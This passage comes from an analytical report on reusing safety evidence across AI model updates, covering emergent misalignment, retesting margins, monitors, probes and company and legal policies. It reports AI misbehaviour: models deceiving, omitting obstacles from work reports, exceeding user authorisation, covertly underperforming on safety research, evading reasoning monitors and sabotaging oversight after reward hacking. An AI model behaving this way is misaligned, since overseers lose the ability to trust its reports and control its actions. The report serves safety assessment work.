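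The effect is less reliable than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They ran the training twice with different random seeds and scored 720 completions from each trained model. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both runs. Another three did so in one run. They also repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their main test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception.

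Checkpoints saved during training show that a little further training can turn a good result into a bad one. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was no more misaligned than its secure copy. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. A customer who tested the checkpoint from step 8 and released the one from step 40 would have seen almost no difference in coding performance.

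Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is avoidable, because developers can stop training early. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of task performance. Stopping early worked less well when the training was closer to the behaviour being tested. Training on reckless medical advice raised misalignment in all 12 models, and stopping early never avoided it while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Some of that rise was to be expected, because the test included questions about human safety and the training taught disregard for it.

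Developers can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. The rate was zero when researchers removed a small set of directions from the model's internal activity throughout training. With zero failures across 83 evaluation clusters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, even if each cluster counts as an independent trial. Adding activity along those directions also produced misalignment in the original model, without fine-tuning. This suggests that the original model could already behave that way, even if ordinary tests rarely showed it.

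A repaired model may pass the old tests without having returned to its earlier state. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, cites work in which some interventions produced models that passed standard evaluations but misbehaved when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Measurements taken before fine-tuning may help testers decide what to test. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those prompts afterwards.

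Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they show that narrow training *can* change behaviour broadly but are little evidence of how often an ordinary update does. Wang and colleagues' results from training on correct answers suggest that well-chosen data is much safer. They also found a less extreme case that a developer could produce by accident. A model that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though it didn't become broadly malicious.

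### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Ordinary updates can change a model's tendencies too. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o that was much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer therefore can't establish that an update is safe by testing its parts one at a time.

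OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good before launch, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations that informed the launch decision tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

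OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. That version used the old weights, so the old evidence applied again, though it still did not cover sycophancy. A company that tracks only product names, rather than exact checkpoints, does not have this option.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, it continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. None of these accounts gives failure rates, so outsiders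 can't tell how large the regression was.

The regression came with an improvement in avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Persistence may account for part of both results, since an agent that keeps going despite obstacles finishes more work but may also exceed its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance was difficult to find. A developer can't assume that a successor will keep its predecessor's good tendencies just because it scores better overall.

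Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So some problems with honest reporting remained even in a version that met OpenAI's standard for release. The capability finding was more stable, as OpenAI placed both models at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

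### The same weights in a different setting

Changing the prompt can make a model's behaviour better or worse. While preparing to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI edited its system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes an experiment in which the prompt had the opposite effect. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as capabilities work. The model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the capabilities versions. Adding instructions to be careful widened the gap by half.

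Marcus Williams, commenting on the experiment, noted that there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy. A simpler explanation is that the model treated the tasks as suspect but avoided refusing openly. Whatever the reason, a developer who measured this tendency with one prompt would have a poor estimate of it under another. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the tendency, so evidence from that model would also have been misleading about the later one.

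A propensity claim may no longer hold when a model gets new tools, because they create opportunities that the tests lacked. Tests of an agent without access to outside services can't show whether it would use them without permission. A new scaffold can also make behaviour worse, as the "map-reduce" design did in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

Giving a model more computation warrants at least a check of existing claims, even if the model's tendencies at each step stay the same. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority once in 10,000 steps on average, and each step is independent. It will do so in about 1% of tasks that take 100 steps. If a larger budget lets it work for 1,000 steps, the figure rises to about 10%. A propensity claim worded per task does not survive this change, though one worded per step may.

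### Safeguards and training records

A monitor outside the model doesn't change when the developer installs a new checkpoint, so a short test may be enough to confirm that it still works. A short test may also be enough after a new system prompt, which may change the form of the text that the monitor reads, or a larger computing budget, which gives it more text to read. New tools are a bigger problem because they can open a route to harm that the monitor doesn't cover.

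A safeguard claim needs to be checked again after further training or a move to a successor model, because a monitor's success depends partly on the model it monitors. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also reports regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, after which OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. A monitor's detection rate on GPT-6 Astra can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6.2 Astra.

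Claims about the developer's training process still hold after any change that leaves the weights alone. If training gave a model no incentive to subvert its developers, as OpenAI claims, that remains true under a new prompt. For a new checkpoint, the developer has to check the records of the added training before extending the claim. If a customer did that training, the developer may not have the records, and then it can't extend the claim. A successor model has its own training history, so the claim doesn't automatically apply to it.

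A claim about a training process may hold without telling us much about the model it produces. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three models showed statistically significant misalignment in one run but not in the other, although only the random seed differed. Some of these pairs of runs may differ only slightly, with one result just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. Even so, the experiments give a developer little reason to expect that repeating a recipe will reproduce the behaviour.

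### Do findings about a model's internals carry over?

Researchers often read a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to recognise some property, such as whether a request is harmful. If probes stopped working after every model update, developers who use them as monitors would have to keep retraining them.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger system. In the successors, the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. Rotation by an angle θ alone would reduce the separation a probe measures to cos θ of its original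 value, or 82% at 35°. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, and their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, barely changed.

Other researchers have tried to reuse feature dictionaries, which break a model's activity into components people can interpret, and circuits, which are groups of components that perform a particular computation. The table includes several results that Tsatsos summarises and one from *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), which used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly.

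| Finding carried over | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for harmful requests | Four base models to eight successors | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set |
| Probe for correct answers | Apertus-8B at training step 400,000 to step 2,627,000 | AUC of 0.74 at the later step |
| Feature dictionary | Mistral-7B, base to chat model | Recovered 98.85% of the loss; a dictionary made for the chat model recovered 99.01% |
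| Feature dictionary | Gemma v1 2B, base to chat model | Poor reconstruction |
| Feature dictionaries | Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, base to chat models | Reconstruction 7% to 8% worse |
| Circuit that tracks which entity has which attribute | A base model to its fine-tuned version | The same components did the same job, more strongly |

These results are encouraging for developers who want to reuse their tools, but limited. AUC measures only how well a probe ranks requests, whereas a monitor also needs a cut-off score above which it raises an alarm. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but the same cut-off would produce more false alarms. A probe's faults can also carry over. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were benign.

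A high score for recovered loss can also hide changes in a model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) applied dictionaries from a base model to its chat version and found that they preserved next-word prediction almost as well as dictionaries made for the chat model, but reconstructed its internal activity less accurately. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts the weight of old features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next word. Those new features could still matter for safety. Tsatsos also cites evidence that some training methods produce a distinct mechanism for refusing requests.

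Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, offers a useful distinction between the information that a model represents and the way it uses that information to answer. He asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers could not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. A standard measure of sensitivity, d′, fell by 0.34. (A d′ of zero means no ability to tell the classes apart, and a d′ of 1 means that their average scores lie one standard deviation apart.)

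Laubrock then copied internal activity from one checkpoint into another to locate the change. From the middle layers onwards, copying activity at the words after the text, where the model takes in the question, transferred the change in the answers, while copying activity at the words of the text itself did not. On a different task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true, several base models represented the truth almost perfectly but still answered badly, and post-training corrected this.

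He also added 2,000 correctly labelled examples about news articles to otherwise identical training data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed. The probes on the text itself changed little. The added examples had therefore changed how the model used information that it already represented.

This is why, for internal mechanisms, the table separates a new checkpoint from further training. A developer can reasonably expect that a model which represented the harmfulness of a request will still do so after an update, and can check this with little effort. The claim that the model refuses *because* it recognises the harm needs new evidence, since training may have changed the link between recognising and refusing. A monitor that reads the representation directly is more likely to remain valid than a claim about how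 the model will act on it.

Fewer claims carry over to a successor built on a different base model. Tsatsos cites experiments in which a direction that revealed hidden triggers worked across models with the same base but not across models with different bases. Changes to prompts, tools or computing budgets leave the mechanism intact, but they may give the model inputs on which nobody has checked the explanation.

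### When the evidence changes and the model does not

A claim can also fail without any change to the model if someone finds a mistake in the measurement. In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis of time horizons, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% correction would lower a reported horizon of five hours to four. If a company had set a threshold at four and a half hours, its finding that the model had reached the threshold would no longer hold. Any finding that a model was below the threshold would still hold, by a wider margin.

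The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI derived from METR's data, a 20% cut amounts to about six weeks of progress. The correction matters for claims close to a threshold and for anyone who read the published figure as exact. If it lowered the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones, it would also make the trend look slower.

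Epoch AI found a larger problem in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Its audit led to a revised version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer key causes correct solutions to be marked wrong, which makes a model look less capable, while a flaw that lets a model guess the answer makes it look more capable. If a model had scored 50% on the old version, and any of the faulty problems might have given the wrong result, its true score could be anywhere between 8% and 92%. The real change would probably be much smaller, since many errors may not have affected whether a model passed, but readers of the old score could not have known that.

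Corrections therefore weaken the asymmetry between capabilities that testers found and those they didn't. Better elicitation can't undo a real success, but an audit can show that an apparent success was an error. A finding is less vulnerable to this if it rests on a result that people can inspect directly. AISI could confirm from its records that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated network, whereas a benchmark score depends on whether the answer key is correct.

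Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores when an error affects both models equally, which would help a developer arguing that a new model is no more capable than an old one. But errors can also affect models unequally. If one model scores 50% and another 45% on a benchmark where 42% of the problems have errors, the faulty problems could account for the whole difference, and a corrected version might reverse the order.

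## When can old evidence be reused, and when must a claim be renewed?

The laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks and 153 participants, while OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Developers can't repeat their most demanding tests after every update, so they have to argue that evidence about one version also supports a claim about another. They can argue this in three ways, each of which relies on an assumption that the old test results don't establish.

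| Argument | Premise it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is no more capable in the relevant respect | A comparison that would have revealed a relevant increase | The comparison measures general ability and misses a gain in the one skill that matters |
| The new version differs only in ways that don't matter | A complete list of the differences, with evidence about their combined effect | Somebody left a difference off the list, or harmless changes interact |
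| The old result left enough margin | A measured distance from the threshold, and a limit on how fast the capability can grow | Growth is faster than expected, or comes in a jump |

The argument from equal capability suits inability claims. If the old version couldn't carry out an attack, and the new one is no better at anything the attack requires, the new one can't carry it out either. The argument gives little support to a propensity claim, because a model can become less honest without becoming more capable. Any weakness in the original test also carries over to the new claim. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the effect was probably small. But if such a test had wrongly placed a model below a threshold, the claim for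 every later model that the company judged "no more capable" would have rested on the same error.

The argument from harmless differences is most convincing when the weights stay the same, for example when a company moves a checkpoint and its scaffold to another data centre. Once training has changed the weights, it is hard to list all the differences and harder to assess them. Each of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o looked beneficial on its own, but together they made the model sycophantic.

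The list must also go back to the last fully tested version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites another's instructions. The researchers planted tasks in which websites used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A reviewer who looked only at the latest round of changes would have found nothing wrong.

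### How much margin is enough?

The argument from margin can be put in numbers. Let c be the capability measured in the last test, T the threshold, d the time in which the capability doubles, and τ the time until the next test. The old finding of "below the threshold" carries over for the whole interval if

c × 2^(τ/d) < T, or equivalently T/c > 2^(τ/d).

If the capability doubles every four months and the company tests every six, the required margin is a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the model must score below about 35% of the threshold. If the threshold is a task that takes an expert 40 hours, the company can reuse its result for six months only if the model managed tasks that take an expert no more than about 14 hours.

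| Time between tests | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 16.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

The calculation needs a quantity that can sensibly double. The length of a task can, but a score of 60% on a benchmark can't.

The right value of d also depends on which models the claim covers. A claim about one fixed checkpoint only has to allow for better prompts, scaffolds and other elicitation. If the claim also covers the company's next models, it has to allow for the whole trend across new models, which is usually much steeper. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 was meant to cover immediate successors within four months. At a doubling time of four months, that would have required a twofold margin.

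Measurement error can use up the margin before any time has passed. METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. A cautious company would start from the upper end, so to claim that such a model and its successors would stay below a threshold for six months, it would need a threshold above 40 × 2.8, or about 113 hours, which is ten times the central estimate.

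The calculation fails when capability jumps suddenly. Suppose that a company's models improve fourfold every eight months, all at once, when it finishes a large training run. The average rate is still one doubling every four months. But three out of four six-month intervals will contain a new model, and capability will then rise by a factor of 4, not 2.8, so a margin of exactly 2.8 would usually be too small. The company can avoid this error by testing every model from a large new training run, whatever the date, and relying on the margin only for smaller updates. In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind similarly planned to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones.

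A jump can also come from steady progress if a dangerous task has many steps. Suppose an attack requires ten steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success. If that chance rises from 70% to 90%, the chance of completing the attack rises about twelvefold, from about 3% to 35%. Someone who tracked only single steps would report a modest improvement.

In 2024, Anthropic conceded that it lacked techniques to confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. It relied on observation and rough estimates, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's chief scientist expects transformative capabilities to appear within a narrow range of perplexity and does not know what they will be.

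### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the margin argument through alert thresholds. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets each alert threshold below the critical level, to get a warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports, citing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, that the company assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level.

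In the notation above, the alert threshold A should be no higher than

A = T / 2^(τ/d).

With six months between tests and a doubling time of four months, A is 35% of T. If the doubling time falls to three months, A has to fall to 25% of T, or the company has to test more often. Google DeepMind's framework provides for both responses if the rate of progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. The framework doesn't give the size of the buffer or the growth rate behind it, so readers can't repeat the calculation.

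Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and these gains are large enough that they could "materially undermine" the reasons for accepting the model's risks. To check for such gains, the company examines checkpoints after each round of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. It considers where the version came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may add short forms of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

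Both conditions concern capability, so an update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable might not lead to a new full assessment. Google DeepMind partly covers this gap with a separate, lower level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, the company periodically assesses the risk from misalignment and may take the model's tendencies into account.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. The response is usually to add safeguards, but the company may instead change the threshold if it judges the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant. This can be reasonable, because an alert based on an easy proxy task may go off years too early. But if a company raised the threshold every time a model reached it, the alert would be useless. The change is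 justified only if separate evidence shows that the critical level is still distant, and if the new threshold leaves room for capabilities to grow before the next test without reaching that level. Outsiders could judge this if the company published both thresholds and its reason for the change.

### How Anthropic's retesting rules changed

Anthropic used to have numerical rules for retesting. The first version of its policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer and an interval of three months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the company first ran a quick assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable in either of two cases:

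- On automated tests in risky domains, it showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.
- Six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated since the last comprehensive assessment. Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no good measure of how much these improvements added.

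The policy required no further testing for models below that standard, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic could not show that a fully tested model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also disclosed that its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Under the margin formula, with a doubling time of four months, moving from three months to six raises the required margin from 1.7 to 2.8. The change was worthwhile if hurried tests had been underestimating models by more than the ratio of the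 new margin to the old, also about 1.7, and harmful if their errors were smaller.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this system. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, adds two occasions on which the company must publish an analysis of a single model between reports:

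- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

These rules give no figure for "significantly", so an auditor with access to Anthropic's records can check the dates of the reports more easily than the judgement that no extra analysis was due. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when employees begin using the model. In exchange, each new report must cover the models' behaviour and the safeguards around them as well as capability, and explain any noteworthy change in safeguards since the previous report. Anthropic must also review in each report whether its decisions to put models into internal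 use between reports still appear reasonable.

A risk report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so a reader could be relying on information that is seven months old. At a doubling time of four months, an inability claim would need a margin of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, unless an analysis between reports had updated it.

Even the old rules were no help once models were no longer clearly below the capability threshold. Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, so it also published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid relying on the capability finding alone.

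### Legal duties to update

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published company policies addressed how often to evaluate models. These policies were voluntary promises until recently, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 now give some of them legal weight.

The Code requires signatories to define "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one "that has not been reached by the model", so they always have a threshold ahead of the model from which to measure a margin. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own safety framework. A developer that ignores a retesting rule in its framework may therefore be breaking the law, which also gives companies a reason to write loose rules. Anthropic handles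 its legal duties in separate documents, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy don't automatically become legally binding under the bill.

OpenAI explains how it intends to meet both sets of rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, it will update its Model Report, the record of its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". OpenAI gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. The second example is valuable because it covers changes in the model's setting even when its weights stay the same. The framework sets no number of days for completing the update, so an auditor would have to look for a deadline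 in the Code itself.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It lists three situations in which it will not consider an update necessary.

| Situation | Reason for relying on the old report | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities have not materially changed since the last update | The model is no more capable | The model's tendencies may have changed |
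| OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month | A newer report will soon exist | Customers may go on using the older model |
| The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code | A comparison supports its safety | The result is only as good as the assessment of the comparison model |

The first exception could let through an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. If such an update left capabilities unchanged, the six-month review would not require a new report. The general duty might still apply, but only if someone noticed the behaviour and concluded that it undermined the case for accepting a "systemic" risk, such as large-scale manipulation.

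The third exception is a carry-over argument by comparison, which is dangerous when repeated. If "similarly safe" allows a new model to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten successive comparisons could multiply the risk by 2.6 even if every model passes. The developer can prevent this by always comparing new models with the same fully assessed model.

California's law is tied more closely to releases. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, though what counts as substantial is open to argument. The safety framework also needs updating, and OpenAI will reassess its own at least once a year and publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

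### Safety cases that stay open

Between periodic reviews, a safety case can go unchecked, so some researchers would maintain it continuously. They connect each claim to something they can measure and decide in advance which values would require reopening the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes three pieces of software for this: a "builder" that updates the case as new test results arrive, a "validator" that helps an outside body check it, and a "registry" that stores the approved versions so that overseers can trace changes.

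OpenAI has accepted part of this idea. When it decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. If each condition also had a measurable indicator, OpenAI could monitor the indicators to tell when to review its decision. A company that runs a coding agent might draw up the following list, with illustrative values.

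| Claim | Indicator | Value that reopens the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is below a capability threshold | Length of task it can complete, compared with the last fully tested version | More than twice as long |
| The monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts at misbehaviour | Misses among 100 planted attempts each week | 4 or more |
| Programmers use the agent only for approved tasks | Unapproved tasks in a weekly sample of sessions | Any that the software failed to block |
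| The company is running the model it tested | Identifier of the checkpoint | Any change |

Choosing the values involves a trade-off between false alarms and undetected changes. If the monitor's true miss rate is 1 in 100, it will miss four or more of 100 planted attempts in about 1.8% of weeks, which gives a 62% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the limit from four misses to five reduces that chance to 16%. But if the miss rate rose to 5 in 100, the stricter limit would catch the change in the first week 74% of the time, and the looser one only 56% of the time. If a company finds the false alarms tiresome, planting more attempts each week would be better than relaxing the limit, because it reduces both kinds of error.

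A continuously maintained safety case can also include claims about the difference between two versions, which are often easier to support than absolute ones. Testers can give both versions the same tasks and count where the results differ. But the possible increases in the failure rate accumulate across updates. If a fully tested version fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and each update could raise that rate by up to 1 in 5,000, then after five updates the evidence only supports a claim that the rate is below 2 in 1,000. The safety case should therefore show the running total as well as the latest difference. Pu and colleagues likewise want evaluators to follow a self-improving system across successive versions, since a score can go up after an update even as outside checks find more errors.

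Indicators can only detect problems that someone chose to measure. OpenAI's launch evaluations for the sycophantic GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so they would not have caused a safety case linked to them to be reopened. People therefore still need to read user reports and use their own judgement about when to reopen a safety case. Google DeepMind partly provides for this, since it may revise a safety case in response to monitoring after release and submits material revisions to an internal governance body.

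### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators faced a similar problem with software that manufacturers wanted to keep retraining. Since 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

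The plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a sealed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The regulator has approved the kind of change allowed and the test, so it does not need to see each version.

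An AI developer could write a plan in the same form, but would struggle to set its limits. The stroke program has one job, which a sealed set of scans can represent fairly well. No comparable set exists for a general-purpose model. The experiments with insecure code showed that narrow training data can have broad effects, so restricting the data used in an update does not restrict how the model's behavior might change. Tests of the update would have to cover much more than the skill the developer meant to improve.

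Plans of this kind suit customers better, who use a model for a narrower purpose. A change plan could refine RobotCorp's revalidation rule by requiring a short test for small edits to the system prompt, a longer test for a new tool, and the full set of tests for a new checkpoint. The company would need evidence that the short test catches the problems that small prompt edits can cause.

The FDA's approval also makes the plan hard to change for convenience. AI developers mostly write and amend their own rules, as Anthropic did when it reworded its CB-2 threshold. An outside body could hold the plan even if it had no power to block a release. If a system modifies itself, the plan should bar it from changing the tests used to decide whether a change is acceptable. Otherwise, the system could stay within its plan by making those tests easier to pass.

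### What does it cost to retest, or not to?

Skipping a test after one small update seldom does much harm, but the risk grows with each skipped test. Suppose each update independently has a 2% chance of making an old claim false. The chance that the claim has become false is about 10% after five untested updates and 33% after twenty. A quick test after each update that caught four out of five such failures would reduce the figure for twenty updates to about 8%.

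Whether a model needs a new full assessment can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Six successive updates that each improve a capability by 30% will together improve it 4.8-fold. If a rule required a full assessment only after a fourfold gain over the previous version, none of the six would qualify. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by comparing each model with the last one to have a comprehensive assessment, so that small gains were counted together. Google DeepMind's framework does the same.

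Retesting everything is expensive and can create risks of its own. Anthropic's experience suggests that teams with too many deadlines will run worse tests. Delay can also keep a bad version in use. A rule requiring full testing before any change would have left users with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for longer, because OpenAI would have had to wait before restoring the earlier one. Developers should need only a short check to restore a version whose evidence is still valid or to tighten a safeguard.

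For other updates, the sensible compromise is for the developer to run a quick test each time and compare the result with the last fully tested version. It should do a full assessment when the quick tests show that the margin is running out, when the model gets new tools or permissions, or when the claim reaches its end date. It should also fully assess an occasional update that has passed the quick test, because otherwise it can't know what share of failures the quick test catches.

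### Withdrawing a claim

When the argument for a claim fails and no replacement is ready, the developer has to withdraw the claim, which doesn't always mean switching off the model. For example, a manager might withdraw the claim that an agent is incapable of harm but keep the agent running behind stronger safeguards. The manager can't keep citing the old claim while engineers look for new evidence.

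Companies mostly leave the decision to the people who approved the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who sits on it. OpenAI gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

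Executives who have defended a release will find it awkward to declare that its justification has failed. Anthropic reduces the problem somewhat by letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and by commissioning an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. A stronger protection would be to agree beforehand that a claim is suspended automatically when certain indicators reach set values, so that executives would have to justify restoring it.

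The rules on who must be told are also incomplete. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. OpenAI reports incidents to authorities where the law requires it and considers whether to contact anyone else. Anthropic publishes its risk reports. These arrangements serve governments, boards and the general public, but they don't give a company like RobotCorp a right to prompt notice when a claim in its own safety case is no longer supported. The AI developers could add that right by keeping a list of the customers who rely on each claim. The registry proposed in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* could hold this list.

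A customer that receives such a notice needs to know whether the claim has been shown to be false or merely lacks evidence. If the claim has been shown to be false, the customer should stop any use that depended on it. If the claim merely lacks evidence, the customer can follow the rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy and act as though the model had crossed the threshold until somebody shows otherwise. It might go back to an earlier checkpoint, remove the agent's access to sensitive systems, or have people approve each action. These are remedies only if the customer still has evidence that covers the reduced configuration, so it should test its fallback before it needs it.

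Withdrawing a claim cannot undo some of its consequences. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and RobotCorp's robots would still be running code that the agent wrote while the claim stood. The withdrawal notice should therefore give the date from which the claim was unsupported, which may be much earlier than the date of withdrawal. If an audit in June finds that a test in January was faulty, customers have five months of work to re-examine.
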